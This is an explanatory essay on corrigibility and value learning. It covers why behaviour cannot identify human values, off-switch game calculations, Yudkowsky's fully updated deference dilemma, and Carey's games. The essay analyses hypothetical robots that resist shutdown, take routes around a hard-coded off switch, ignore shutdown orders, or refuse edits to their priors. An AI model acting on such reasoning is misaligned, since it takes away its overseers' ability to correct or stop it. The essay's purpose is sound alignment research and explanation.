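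That argument is a proof for any programming language in which the additions are short. Most ordinary languages seem to qualify, since picking the move with the highest reward takes only a brief loop. But someone could invent a language where the symbol 0 alone stands for the sensible explanation and every alternative takes an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

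The proof also doesn't show that a degenerate explanation is more probable than the sensible one. It shows only that degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. The prior therefore favors a degenerate explanation only if the sensible one is longer.

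Armstrong and Mindermann believe that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate explanations, but they offer this only as a conjecture (number 9 in their paper). Their first argument for it is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. The degenerate explanations don't include these details. Under the greedy explanation, for example, the person never makes a mistake.

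They also argue that knowing all of a person's behaviour would not settle what counts as a bias. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which answers to certain gambling puzzles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

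The sensible explanation could still be the shortest. Human biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour that any explanation has to reproduce. If a brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might describe both. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to contain it and add something. Observers could also disagree because some of them are wrong. The long search for a theory is weak evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann partly concede when they call it indicative and not a proof.

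The mirrored explanation is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable language, reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the program's length. For the chess player, a programmer might only have to swap "best" with "worst" and "win" with "loss", which needn't change the length at all. If one version were a few bits shorter, the learner would favour it only because of a quirk of the programming language.

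Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length may not exclude the greedy explanation, even though it is slow to run because its planner has to consult her whole policy once for every possible move. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it still wouldn't be excluded if the planner could read the program for the reward function and take a shortcut. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as a player who is indifferent in some positions and greedy in others. It also wouldn't exclude the mirrored explanation, whose two parts are about as complex as those of the sensible one.

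### Asking people, and looking inside them

An obvious reply is that the chess player could tell the robot what she wants. After losing her queen, she might say, "That was a blunder, I was trying to win." People often describe their own mistakes this way, and others understand them without needing a theorem.

But what she says is also behaviour, and the learner has to interpret it. The mirrored explanation therefore covers her remarks as well as her moves: she wants to lose, and she chooses whatever seems worst for that aim. Telling a helpful robot that she wants to win fits this explanation, because the robot would then try to help her win. Almost everyone would rightly dismiss the explanation, but they would be relying on the belief that people usually mean what they say. The learner can't check that belief against her behaviour without first knowing what she wants.

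Relying on what people say about their values also has practical limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A learner that trusted every self-report could infer different values from the same person on different days.

People also largely agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Spectators at the chess club don't argue about whether she was trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Theorem 1 applies to the spectators as well as to the robot, and that the spectators' agreement shows they share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people value, or about what counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't supply.

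This reply supports much of the optimists' case, because if people can understand each other using shared assumptions, a machine with the same assumptions might understand them too. But agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions are correct, and it is weakest where cultures or individuals differ about what is rational.

A modest normative assumption can rule out several of these explanations. Suppose the learner assumes that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. Under the mirrored explanation, the chess player wants to lose. Random moves would lose almost every game at the club, far more than she does, so the learner can reject that explanation. It can reject the anti-greedy explanation for the same reason, and the indifferent one because someone who wants nothing can't do better than random play. The greedy explanation satisfies the assumption, since it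 makes her perfect at getting what she wants. To exclude it, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that people care about results and not only about making particular moves.

Evidence about what happens inside a person's head might reduce the number of assumptions needed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house, kings over tens. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be trusting the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he does. The call is consistent with both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite reward functions.

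If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which suggests that she wants money. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which suggests that she wants Bob. But these interpretations depend on the labels in the code meaning what they appear to mean, and a brain has no labels. Someone would have to decide which pattern of neurons counts as an estimate of winning and which as a wish to win. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised the same difficulty in an online exchange with Armstrong. He asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it would only if there were also a method for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in the model.

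### Learning mistakes and values together

Many researchers get around the problem by assuming a planner, usually a rational one with some noise, and then inferring the reward function. This is risky because the assumed planner may be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that in some settings even a tiny error in the planner can produce an almost unlimited error in the reward function.

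*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) concentrates on the planner, looking for biases in what people pay attention to when they plan. Its method solves only for these biases, choosing the ones that make a person's actions most probable. Such a method might measure how often the chess player overlooks a bishop on the far side of the board, provided it assumed that she was trying to win. The paper acknowledges that such estimates depend on an accurate model of the process behind the behaviour.

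Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a planner by training a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the true rewards are known. In one set of tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal, but the demonstrations led to the wrong place, and in the most extreme version to the mirror image of the goal. After training on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards, the network inferred rewards good enough to train nearly optimal behaviour. This worked because the demonstrations were wrong in a consistent way that the network could learn to reverse.

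It could also learn from gestures. In a harder task, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Standard methods that imitate the demonstration made no progress.

These results are compatible with Theorem 1 because the network learned from the true rewards as well as from behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues took those rewards from the simulator, and they say that their method replaces an assumption about the planner with an assumption that such labels are available. The method also requires the people it later serves to behave in the same way as those in the training examples. A network trained on players who were trying to win would treat someone who was trying to lose as a bad player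 and help her to win.

Nobody can look up the true rewards for human values in general, so someone would have to supply the labels. For example, researchers could pay chess players to win, label winning as the players' goal, and train a network on their games. The researchers would be assuming that the players cared more about the money than about other things, such as sparing a friend's feelings, and the network would learn that normative assumption.

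## Does uncertainty that can never be resolved give a reason to defer?

A learner cannot tell from the chess player's moves whether she wants to win or to lose, however many games it watches. Optimists hope that such lasting uncertainty will keep a robot letting people stop it. We can use the off-switch game to test this hope because it quantifies what the robot gains by waiting for a person's decision.

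### Acting on the average

Suppose a robot has to book Harriet's next flight. The only seats left are an aisle seat and a wall seat without a window, the sale closes in a minute, and Harriet can't be reached. Based on her old bookings and its prior, the robot assigns a probability of 95 per cent to "she likes the view" and 5 per cent to "she likes the wall". If she likes the view, the windowless seat is 1 point worse for her than the aisle seat. If she likes the wall, it is 4 points better. The expected difference is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 4 = −0.75, so the robot books the aisle seat. A robot that was certain the windowless seat was 0.75 points worse would do the same.

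This holds for a whole sequence of decisions as well as for one, provided the robot can't learn any more about the reward function. It is the fact behind Russell's concession about averaging, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it well known at the start of the off-switch paper. Schwarzer and colleagues prove a version of it, adapting a result that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. Let R̄ be the average reward function, which gives each state the average of the rewards that the remaining functions give it, weighted by their probabilities. For any policy,

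average over R of (expected total reward under R) = expected total reward under R̄.

The proof relies on the fact that the average of a sum of rewards is the sum of their averages. The best policy for the unsure robot is therefore also best for a robot that is certain of R̄. The unsure robot would still report 95 per cent if asked what it believed, but its doubt no longer affects its actions. It in effect has a fixed objective, and so it has the usual reason to avoid being switched off.

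The average also depends on the scale of the rewards, which Harriet's choices can't reveal. "She likes the wall" fits her bookings equally well if the windowless seat is worth 40 points to her instead of 4. At 40 points, the average is −0.95 + 2 = 1.05, and the robot books the windowless seat. The scale has to come from the robot's prior, and it determines how much influence each explanation has on the average.

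### How well her decision has to track her utility

An off switch is supposed to prevent all this by giving the robot something more to learn. Whether it does depends on how closely the person's decision follows the utility of the action. Theorem 2 drops the assumption, made in Theorem 1 of the same paper, that she never makes a mistake.

Let the robot's belief about the utility *U* be a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead if its utility is *U*. Waiting is then worth E[π(*U*) · *U*] to the robot, since she receives *U* only if she lets the action through. A standard identity for normal distributions splits this into two parts:

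E[π(*U*) · *U*] = μE[π(*U*)] + σ²E[dπ/d*U*].

The derivative dπ/d*U* is how much more likely she becomes to allow the action for each extra point of utility. Without her, the robot could get μ by acting, or 0 by switching itself off if μ is negative. Subtracting the better of these gives the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ²E[dπ/d*U*] − |μ|Pr(C).

C stands for a correction, in which she overrules the robot's best guess by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad, and Pr(C) is the probability of a correction. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on *U*. The second term is what it would expect to lose from being overruled if her decision had nothing to do with *U*, as when lightning trips the switch.

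Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 3, with a standard deviation of 4. The person sees the action's value with a random error, and allows the action if the value she sees is above zero.

| Standard deviation of her error | Gain because her decision tracks *U* | Loss from being overruled | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 1.22 | −0.73 |
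| So large that she decides at random | 0 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

If the robot is more uncertain, even a poor judge can be worth consulting. When σ rises from 4 to 16, Δ for the person with an error of 12 rises from −0.73 to 3.73. In the last row, Δ stays the same however uncertain the robot becomes, because σ² is multiplied by zero. If the person tended to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the first term would be negative and more uncertainty would make waiting worse.

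Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and a toddler who hits a big red button is unlikely to have spotted a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her the button.

The same result holds without a bell-shaped belief in the example from the first section, where an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. A person who presses the switch with probability *q*, whatever the action's true value, has the same effect as the lightning. Waiting is then worth 2.8(1 − *q*), which is never more than the 2.8 from acting at once. Raising the stakes to +100 and −143 makes the robot far more uncertain about the action's value, but the average is still 2.8, so the value of waiting doesn't change.

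People usually fall somewhere between faultless and random. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, cover every such case, with any belief on the robot's side and any kind of irrationality on the person's. She has only two options, so her irrationality comes down to the chance that she picks the worse one. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case. With *r*₁ for her reliability when the action is good and *r*₂ for her reliability when it is bad, waiting in the +10/−8 example is worth

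6*r*₁ − 3.2(1 − *r*₂).

If she is equally reliable at judging good and bad actions, the robot should wait for her decision as long as she is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Waiting is still worthwhile if she catches every bad action but blocks half the good ones, because its expected value is 3, compared with 2.8 for acting immediately. Waiting gains nothing if she approves everything. The spread of the robot's belief matters only through the averages and through whether her decision separates good actions from bad ones.

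### Values that never show in her choices

A person's choices might reflect only part of her utility. Suppose a robot offers to fell an old tree outside a woman's kitchen. She will decide by how she would feel this year, which is worth +10 if she would enjoy the light (probability 0.6) and −8 if she would miss the tree (probability 0.4). Her utility also includes how she will feel in ten years, but she never takes that into account in anything she does. The robot assigns this hidden part an expected value of *m*, whether or not she would miss the tree this year.

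Felling the tree at once is worth 2.8 + *m*. If the robot waits, she agrees 60 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 + *m*) = 6 + 0.6*m*. Waiting is better than acting only if

6 + 0.6*m* > 2.8 + *m*, which means *m* < 8.

The limit is 8 because a refusal tells the robot that felling the tree would cost her 8 points this year, and a larger hidden benefit would outweigh that. (If *m* is below −10, the robot does best to drop the idea without asking, since even a felling that she approved would harm her on average.)

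The variance of the hidden part doesn't affect the calculation. If *m* is 0, the gain from waiting is 3.2, the same as without a hidden part, whether her feelings in ten years are worth plus or minus 1 or plus or minus 1,000. Now suppose they are equally likely to be worth +109 or −91, so that *m* is 9. Acting is then worth 11.8 and waiting 11.4, so the robot fells the tree without asking, even though it assigns a 50% chance to her bitterly regretting it in ten years. Nothing she does could change *m*, because it comes from the robot's prior.

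The most favourable case for the optimists is *m* = 0, and even there the lasting doubt adds nothing to the gain from waiting. The robot waits because it doesn't know how she would feel this year. If it learns that, for instance from a conversation about her garden, the whole gain of 3.2 disappears, even though its doubt about the next ten years is unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the two parts are unrelated. But a robot might believe that people who would miss a tree this year would miss it even more in ten years. Her refusal would then be evidence about both parts, and the robot would have more reason to wait and see whether she refuses. Since she never acts on the hidden part, nothing she does could confirm that belief. This extra reason to defer would therefore also come from the robot's prior.

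### The mirrored pair

The two explanations of the chess player leave a different kind of doubt, because her veto means something different under each. Suppose a robot could enter her in a tournament that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her. The robot gives weight *w* to the explanation that she is rational, and 1 − *w* to the one that she is reversed and picks whatever is worst for her.

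If she is rational, she accepts when the tournament is worth +1 and refuses when it is worth −1, so waiting for her answer is worth ½. If she is reversed, she accepts only when it is worth −1, and waiting is worth −½. Overall, waiting is worth

*w* × ½ − (1 − *w*) × ½ = *w* − ½.

Entering her in the tournament without asking and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average, so the robot waits if *w* is above one half. Her answer doesn't change *w*, because she is equally likely to accept under either explanation. Her other choices don't change it either, as long as the robot treats the two explanations as exact mirror images. If the robot assumed that most people enjoy tournaments, her acceptance would count slightly in favour of her being rational, but the robot would then be relying on a normative assumption.

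A robot with *w* = 0.99 can therefore stay unsure about her rationality for ever and still have a good reason to defer, worth 0.49. It waits because it doesn't know what she will say about this tournament, not because of its permanent doubt about her rationality, as the optimists hoped. The gain from deferring is largest, at ½, when *w* is 1 and the robot has no such doubt, and it falls to zero when *w* is ½ and the doubt is greatest. Once the robot can predict that she would accept, entering her at once and asking first are both worth 2*w* − 1, or 0.98 for this robot, so it gains nothing by asking.

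A robot with *w* below one half would prefer to hear her answer and do the opposite, so it would go ahead when she objected. At *w* = 0.1, obeying her is worth −0.4 and defying her is worth +0.4. Wängberg and colleagues treat the game with a reversed person as a contest in which the robot loses whatever she gains, even though it is trying to serve her.

In their formula, waiting for a single answer is worth 0.1 whether the person has a 40 per cent chance of being reversed or answers wrongly at random four times in ten. The two cases differ if the robot can ask again. If the random errors are independent, the majority of a hundred answers about the same tournament will be right about 97 per cent of the time. The possibly reversed person gives the same answer a hundred times, and it still has only a 60 per cent chance of being right.

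A designer who wants the robot to take a veto seriously has to set *w* near 1, because no observed behaviour will move it there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes the premise that human interventions are informative as "itself an engineering commitment".

### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is a dilemma. If people's behaviour carries information about the values that the robot is unsure of, the robot can study people, learn what it needs to know, and then stop deferring. If it doesn't, a person's decision to press the switch carries no information about those values either, so uncertainty about them never gave the robot a reason to defer.

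Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with a robot that thinks people want as many blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples as possible, and considers the three equally likely. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. It could now make half red paperclips and half yellow staples, which would achieve half of what is possible whichever of the two people want. Or it could let itself be switched off and leave people to pursue what they really want, which is better if they would achieve more than half of what the robot could. If a thousand incompatible goals remained possible instead of two, people would only need to achieve more than a thousandth. At this stage of the example, greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to be switched off.

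But the robot can also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the right ones. If it is a better manufacturer than they are and can find out easily, this is better than every other option on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own game, where the robot has no other source of information.

### If behaviour carries information

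Learning elsewhere is better than deferring only if the other source is reliable enough. In the +10/−8 example, waiting for a person who is always right is worth 6. A robot that disabled the switch and found out the truth for itself would also get 6, so the choice would depend on small things such as the effort of asking. If she is right nine times in ten, waiting is worth 5.08, and a source that is always right is better. But a source that is right only eight times in ten is worth 4.16, so the robot should wait for her.

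A robot may also be able to ask her and then decide for itself. Neth separates this from deferring, which commits the robot in advance to following her answer. In his example, the value of a hotel booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 if the robot can be certain that her answer reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that it doesn't, because she is lying or deceiving herself or the robot has misheard, booking without her consent is better. At 2 per cent, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel after the robot hears "no". Booking is then still worth nearly 3 points on average, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The robot could still ask her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

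Hearing a person's answer and then choosing can't be worse for the robot than hearing the same answer and having to obey it. So a need for information gives the robot a reason to prefer being bound by her answer only if being bound changes that answer. It might, since a person who knows the robot can overrule her has less reason to think hard about the question. The robot might therefore get its best information by letting her make a binding decision, but this reason to defer lasts only until the robot can predict her considered answers.

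The off-switch game also ends after one decision, so a robot that is switched off loses no later opportunities. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a blog post whose title uses an older name for assistance games, extends the game to many rounds. In its 100-round example, the robot proposes an action and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but it has 99 rounds left and another action it hasn't asked about. Its best policy is therefore to ignore the instruction, do nothing for now, and propose the other action next. The post fixes this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses to switch the robot off, it can conclude that none of its actions would help her, so it loses nothing by complying.

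The repair works less well if she makes mistakes, which are more likely when she has to judge plans with many steps. Breaking the plans into small steps helps her judge them, but then the robot has to ask about every mug it picks up, which takes up her time. The post gives some reassurance that the disobedient robots in its examples usually paused or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action she had just rejected. But those robots correctly modeled how her decisions related to her utility. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey altogether.

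Expecting to learn more also changes what a robot does beforehand. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an agent that has a fixed chance at each step of finding out the true reward function. Until it finds out, its best policy balances doing well by the average reward function against preserving power, measured by how much the agent could achieve, on average over the possible functions, once it knew which was true. Power gets more weight when the chance of finding out is higher. Preserving power makes the agent careful in some ways, because it avoids destroying things that might turn out to matter. But it can also give a robot a reason to stay on, because a robot that is switched off can't use what it would have learned.

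In his 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell replied that staying on to observe is also an action, and the robot should ask about it too unless observing is sure to be harmless. That is correct as long as the robot can't predict the answer and the person is the best judge of it. But, as with the hotel, the robot could come to expect that she would object and think she was mistaken.

If the robot really did learn what people value, it would be benign, in Russell's view, for it to stop deferring to the off switch. This half of the dilemma is dangerous only if what the robot has learned is wrong or incomplete, and it could easily be missing the values that behaviour can't reveal.

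### If behaviour carries no information

A robot might let people switch it off because it expects them to bring about a better outcome than it would, as well as to learn from their choice. It might expect this even if it could never find out why their outcome would be better. In the office supplies example, people who switched the robot off would go on to make what they wanted, and the robot valued that whether or not it was still running.

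Yudkowsky answers that what people do after the shutdown either depends on the values the robot is unsure of or doesn't. If it does, their behaviour carries information about those values after all. Otherwise, people will do the same thing whichever of the remaining reward functions is true. The robot could then do that itself, or do anything else that scores higher on the average of those functions. Switching off can't be better than the robot's best option unless people can do something that the robot can't.

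A person may know facts that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could be missing some fact that makes its plan a disaster, and she might know that fact. Her veto would then be worth having, but it would give the robot information about the world rather than about her values, and the robot might eventually get the same information elsewhere.

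People may also act on their values in ways that the robot never sees. Suppose a family would gradually work out how they wanted to live if the robot left them alone, but not if it was watching. Their later choices would depend on their true values, and the robot could neither observe those choices nor imitate them in advance. So it would have a reason to withdraw that no amount of observation could remove. This is an exception to Yudkowsky's dilemma, since the information exists but the robot can't get it. The exception doesn't cover values that are unidentifiable from any behaviour, because those wouldn't affect what the family did in private either.

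A robot with no reason to defer may also have no reason to resist. If the robot gives equal weight to the two explanations of the chess player, every result of her games is worth zero on average, and it has no preference between staying on and being switched off. If disabling the switch had even the slightest disadvantage, the robot would leave it alone. But the robot would be useless to her for the same reason. Designers who want a useful machine will give it a prior under which some actions are clearly better than others, and it will then prefer that people not stop it from taking them.

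The dilemma also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, though there are other rules for choosing under uncertainty, and that new questions about people's values eventually run out. Neth draws a more immediate conclusion from his hotel example. Making the machine uncertain was meant to spare designers from having to specify a person's reward function correctly. But if her signals can mislead, the machine's prior determines whether it defers at all, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as the reward function.

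## What settles the values that evidence leaves open, and can people correct it?

A robot takes the chess player's veto seriously only if it starts out trusting her, because nothing she does can earn that trust. Its designers have to build that trust into the prior and the human model. These also settle every other question that her behaviour leaves open, so anyone who wants a different answer has to change them.

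### Why more data does not change the answer

Statisticians often work with models in which data can determine some quantities but not others. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule. Let φ be what the data can determine and λ be the rest. For any data *D*,

p(λ | φ, *D*) = p(λ | φ).

The left side is what the learner believes about λ for a given φ after seeing the data, and the right side is what it believed before. The two are equal however much data there is.

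The office drinks machine dispenses coffee half the time and tea half the time. The office worker's choices show that pressing the button is worth 3 to her on average, but not how much more she values one drink than the other. The two values must add up to 6, so if the robot's prior allows each drink to be worth anything from 0 to 10, they can differ by at most 6. If the average had been 9, they could have differed by at most 2. The robot has therefore learned something about the difference, but only because its prior set those limits. Its probabilities within the remaining range still come from the prior, and another year of watching her press the button won't change them.

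*The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, says that "there is no Bayesian free lunch". A suitable prior gives an analyst an answer for every unknown quantity, but the data may have contributed nothing to some of those answers.

A designer might try to avoid dictating the answer by making an assumption tentative, for example by giving "people usually know what is good for them" a probability of 90 per cent. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* examines assumptions that may or may not hold. Data can sometimes discredit a false one, but in some models no amount of data brings the assumption's probability to 0 or 1, so the learner stays unsure of it and the designer's 90 per cent still affects what the learner does.

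Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, reaches a similar conclusion from David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, conforming to other people, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the machine. The record of the choice is the same in every case, so Spizzirri argues that more records can't settle which choices ought to guide the machine.

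### Truths the learner excludes and truths it never favours

A learner can fail to find the truth because its prior gives the truth no probability, or because the evidence never favours the truth over a rival explanation. The table shows what happens to the probability of the truth when there is one rival.

| Starting probability of the truth | How well the truth predicts each observation, compared with its rival | Probability after 10 observations | Probability after 40 observations |
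|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as well | 0 | 0 |
| One in a billion | Twice as well | About one in a million | 99.9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | Equally well | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

Russell's advice to use a prior that excludes nothing solves the problem in the top row. Even a prior probability of one in a billion is enough for the robot to learn the truth if people's behaviour keeps favouring it. But the advice doesn't help in the bottom row, where the truth was never excluded. If Harriet likes the wall but all her bookings fit a liking for the view just as well, the robot will keep giving the truth a probability of 5 per cent.

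It is also harder than it sounds to give the robot a prior that excludes nothing. Spizzirri points out that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no single numerical scale represents anyone's values completely, and every hypothesis in the robot's prior is false. Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and a robot might serve people well with an approximation. But watching people for longer wouldn't show the robot that it was using an approximation, because it would interpret everything they did as the pursuit of some utility function.

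### When the human model is wrong

A learner's model of how humans behave can lead it to infer the wrong values even if its prior over reward functions is sensible. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. The learner assumes that she loses 1 point for doing the work and tries to infer how much she values finishing.

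They gave the learner two human models. Under one, Alice is rational apart from random errors. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, so after six days without it, this learner is very confident that she doesn't care. When she finally writes it, the learner infers that her choices were mostly random, and its estimate returns almost to its starting value. The other model allows for people who give too much weight to the present. A learner with this model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

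More data might not expose a wrong model if the learner chooses models by how well they predict. In another example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal, but has small errors about how the tasks lead to it, might predict less accurately. The first model's mistake would show if a short cut to the goal became available, because it would predict that she carries on with the boring tasks.

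Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a learner with a correct model of what someone values should predict the details of their behavior better, because people studying for an exam behave differently from people studying for fun. They reply that linguists expected models of grammatical structure to predict the next word of a sentence better, but models that mostly ignored that structure did better.

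Their hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many situations, but people who know about addiction may still doubt that he values it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would miss a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

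They describe unidentifiability and misspecification as related but different problems, and Bob's case can involve both. A human model without addiction is misspecified because it can't represent someone who smokes without valuing it. If a designer adds addiction, the model can represent such a person, but the learner may still be unable to tell from his behavior whether he is an addict or a contented smoker.

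### Telling the machine, stopping it and editing it

People could try to correct a learner by telling it something, by stopping it, or by editing its prior or its model of humans. Suppose a robot buys Bob's cigarettes. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to Bob valuing smoking and 10 per cent to him only being addicted. Each packet is worth +2 to him if he values smoking and −8 if he is only addicted. Buying a packet is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 on average, so the robot buys it.

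Bob now tells the robot that he wishes he could stop. If, in the robot's human model, 60 per cent of smokers say this whether or not they value smoking, the remark does not change the robot's belief about Bob's values, however often he repeats it. If 80 per cent of unwilling smokers say it in the model but only 20 per cent of willing ones do, the probability that he values smoking falls from 90 to 69 per cent. A packet is then worth about −1.1, and the robot stops buying them. How far the remark can correct the robot's belief about Bob therefore depends on its human model.

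The person can't fix this by telling the robot that its human model is wrong, because the robot will use that same model to interpret what he says. Designers could give the robot several human models and a probability for each, and his remarks might then make some models more probable relative to others. But the designers would still supply the robot's starting probabilities and its assumptions about what he would say under each model.

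Stopping the robot, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the robot believes. If Bob's sister switches it off, it buys no cigarettes. But if she switches it on again with the same beliefs, it will go back to the shop. It might treat being stopped as evidence, but it would have to interpret that evidence with its human model too. Stopping the robot prevents harm and gives people time to edit it, but doesn't change its inductive bias.

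A programmer can edit the bias directly by changing the 90 per cent to 10 per cent or rewriting the assumptions about what smokers say. But a learner able to prevent the edit will evaluate it using its existing prior. Each packet is worth 1 point to Bob under the robot's current beliefs. After the edit, the robot would stop buying them, so if Bob smokes 300 packets a year, it calculates that he would lose 300 points a year.

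The programmer's request might itself be evidence. Suppose the robot thinks programmers are ten times as likely to ask for this edit if Bob is an unwilling smoker. The odds that he values smoking then fall from 9:1 to 9:10, and a packet is worth about −3.3, so the robot stops buying cigarettes even without the edit. But it still thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that he values smoking. It therefore regards 10 per cent as too low, and has a reason to refuse the edit if the difference would affect a later decision. This is Yudkowsky's dilemma about informative behaviour, applied to edits instead of the off switch.

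Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference website about AI alignment, makes the point in general terms. Editing a learner's prior changes the reward function it would end up acting on after collecting all the evidence it reasonably could. The learner therefore has a reason to resist the edit, just as a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being given a new one. The article adds that, as with shutdown, a learner that can foresee this change has a reason to resist before it has finished learning.

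### When the error is in the program

An error in the learner's program can have the same effect as a bad prior. Carey showed this with a series of small games. In each game, a person has one of two equally likely sets of values, and only she knows which. A risky action is worth +2 to her under one set and −50 under the other, while a safe action is worth +1 under both. She recommends an action, and the robot then chooses.

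In one case out of ten, the robot's program contains a sign error, and the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either +2 or +54. Both figures are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends and whatever it has learned about her. She loses 50 points when the program is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which happens 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. In the other 95 per cent of cases she gains at most 2 points, so her average result is at best −0.6.

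Carey then added an off switch in several versions. In all but the first, the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, so its calculations can't override an order to shut down.

| Version of the off switch | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
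| Hard-coded, but the robot can take a route where the switch doesn't work | Takes that route | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward to the robot for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the robot without the error | 0 |
| As above, but shutting down is worth as much to the robot as carrying on, and the other route costs it a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| As above, but the other route gains it a little | Takes the other route | Negative |

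In the second row, the person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gets 1 point from the nine robots in ten that work properly and nothing from the faulty one. The last two rows use a method called utility indifference, which is supposed to leave a robot with no preference about being shut down. Its success depends on small details, such as whether the robot could use the parts of its off switch for something else. If the designers made the robot exactly indifferent, its choice would be undefined. They could tell it to obey whenever it was indifferent, but Carey points out that it would then ask for permission so often that letting it act by itself would have little point.

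Carey also criticises a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot obeys every order for a trial period while checking whether its model of the person predicts the orders accurately. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. But this check can fail if the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same. If the person keeps ordering the good action, the robot's predictions look perfect, and after the trial it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could permanently ignore orders to shut down.

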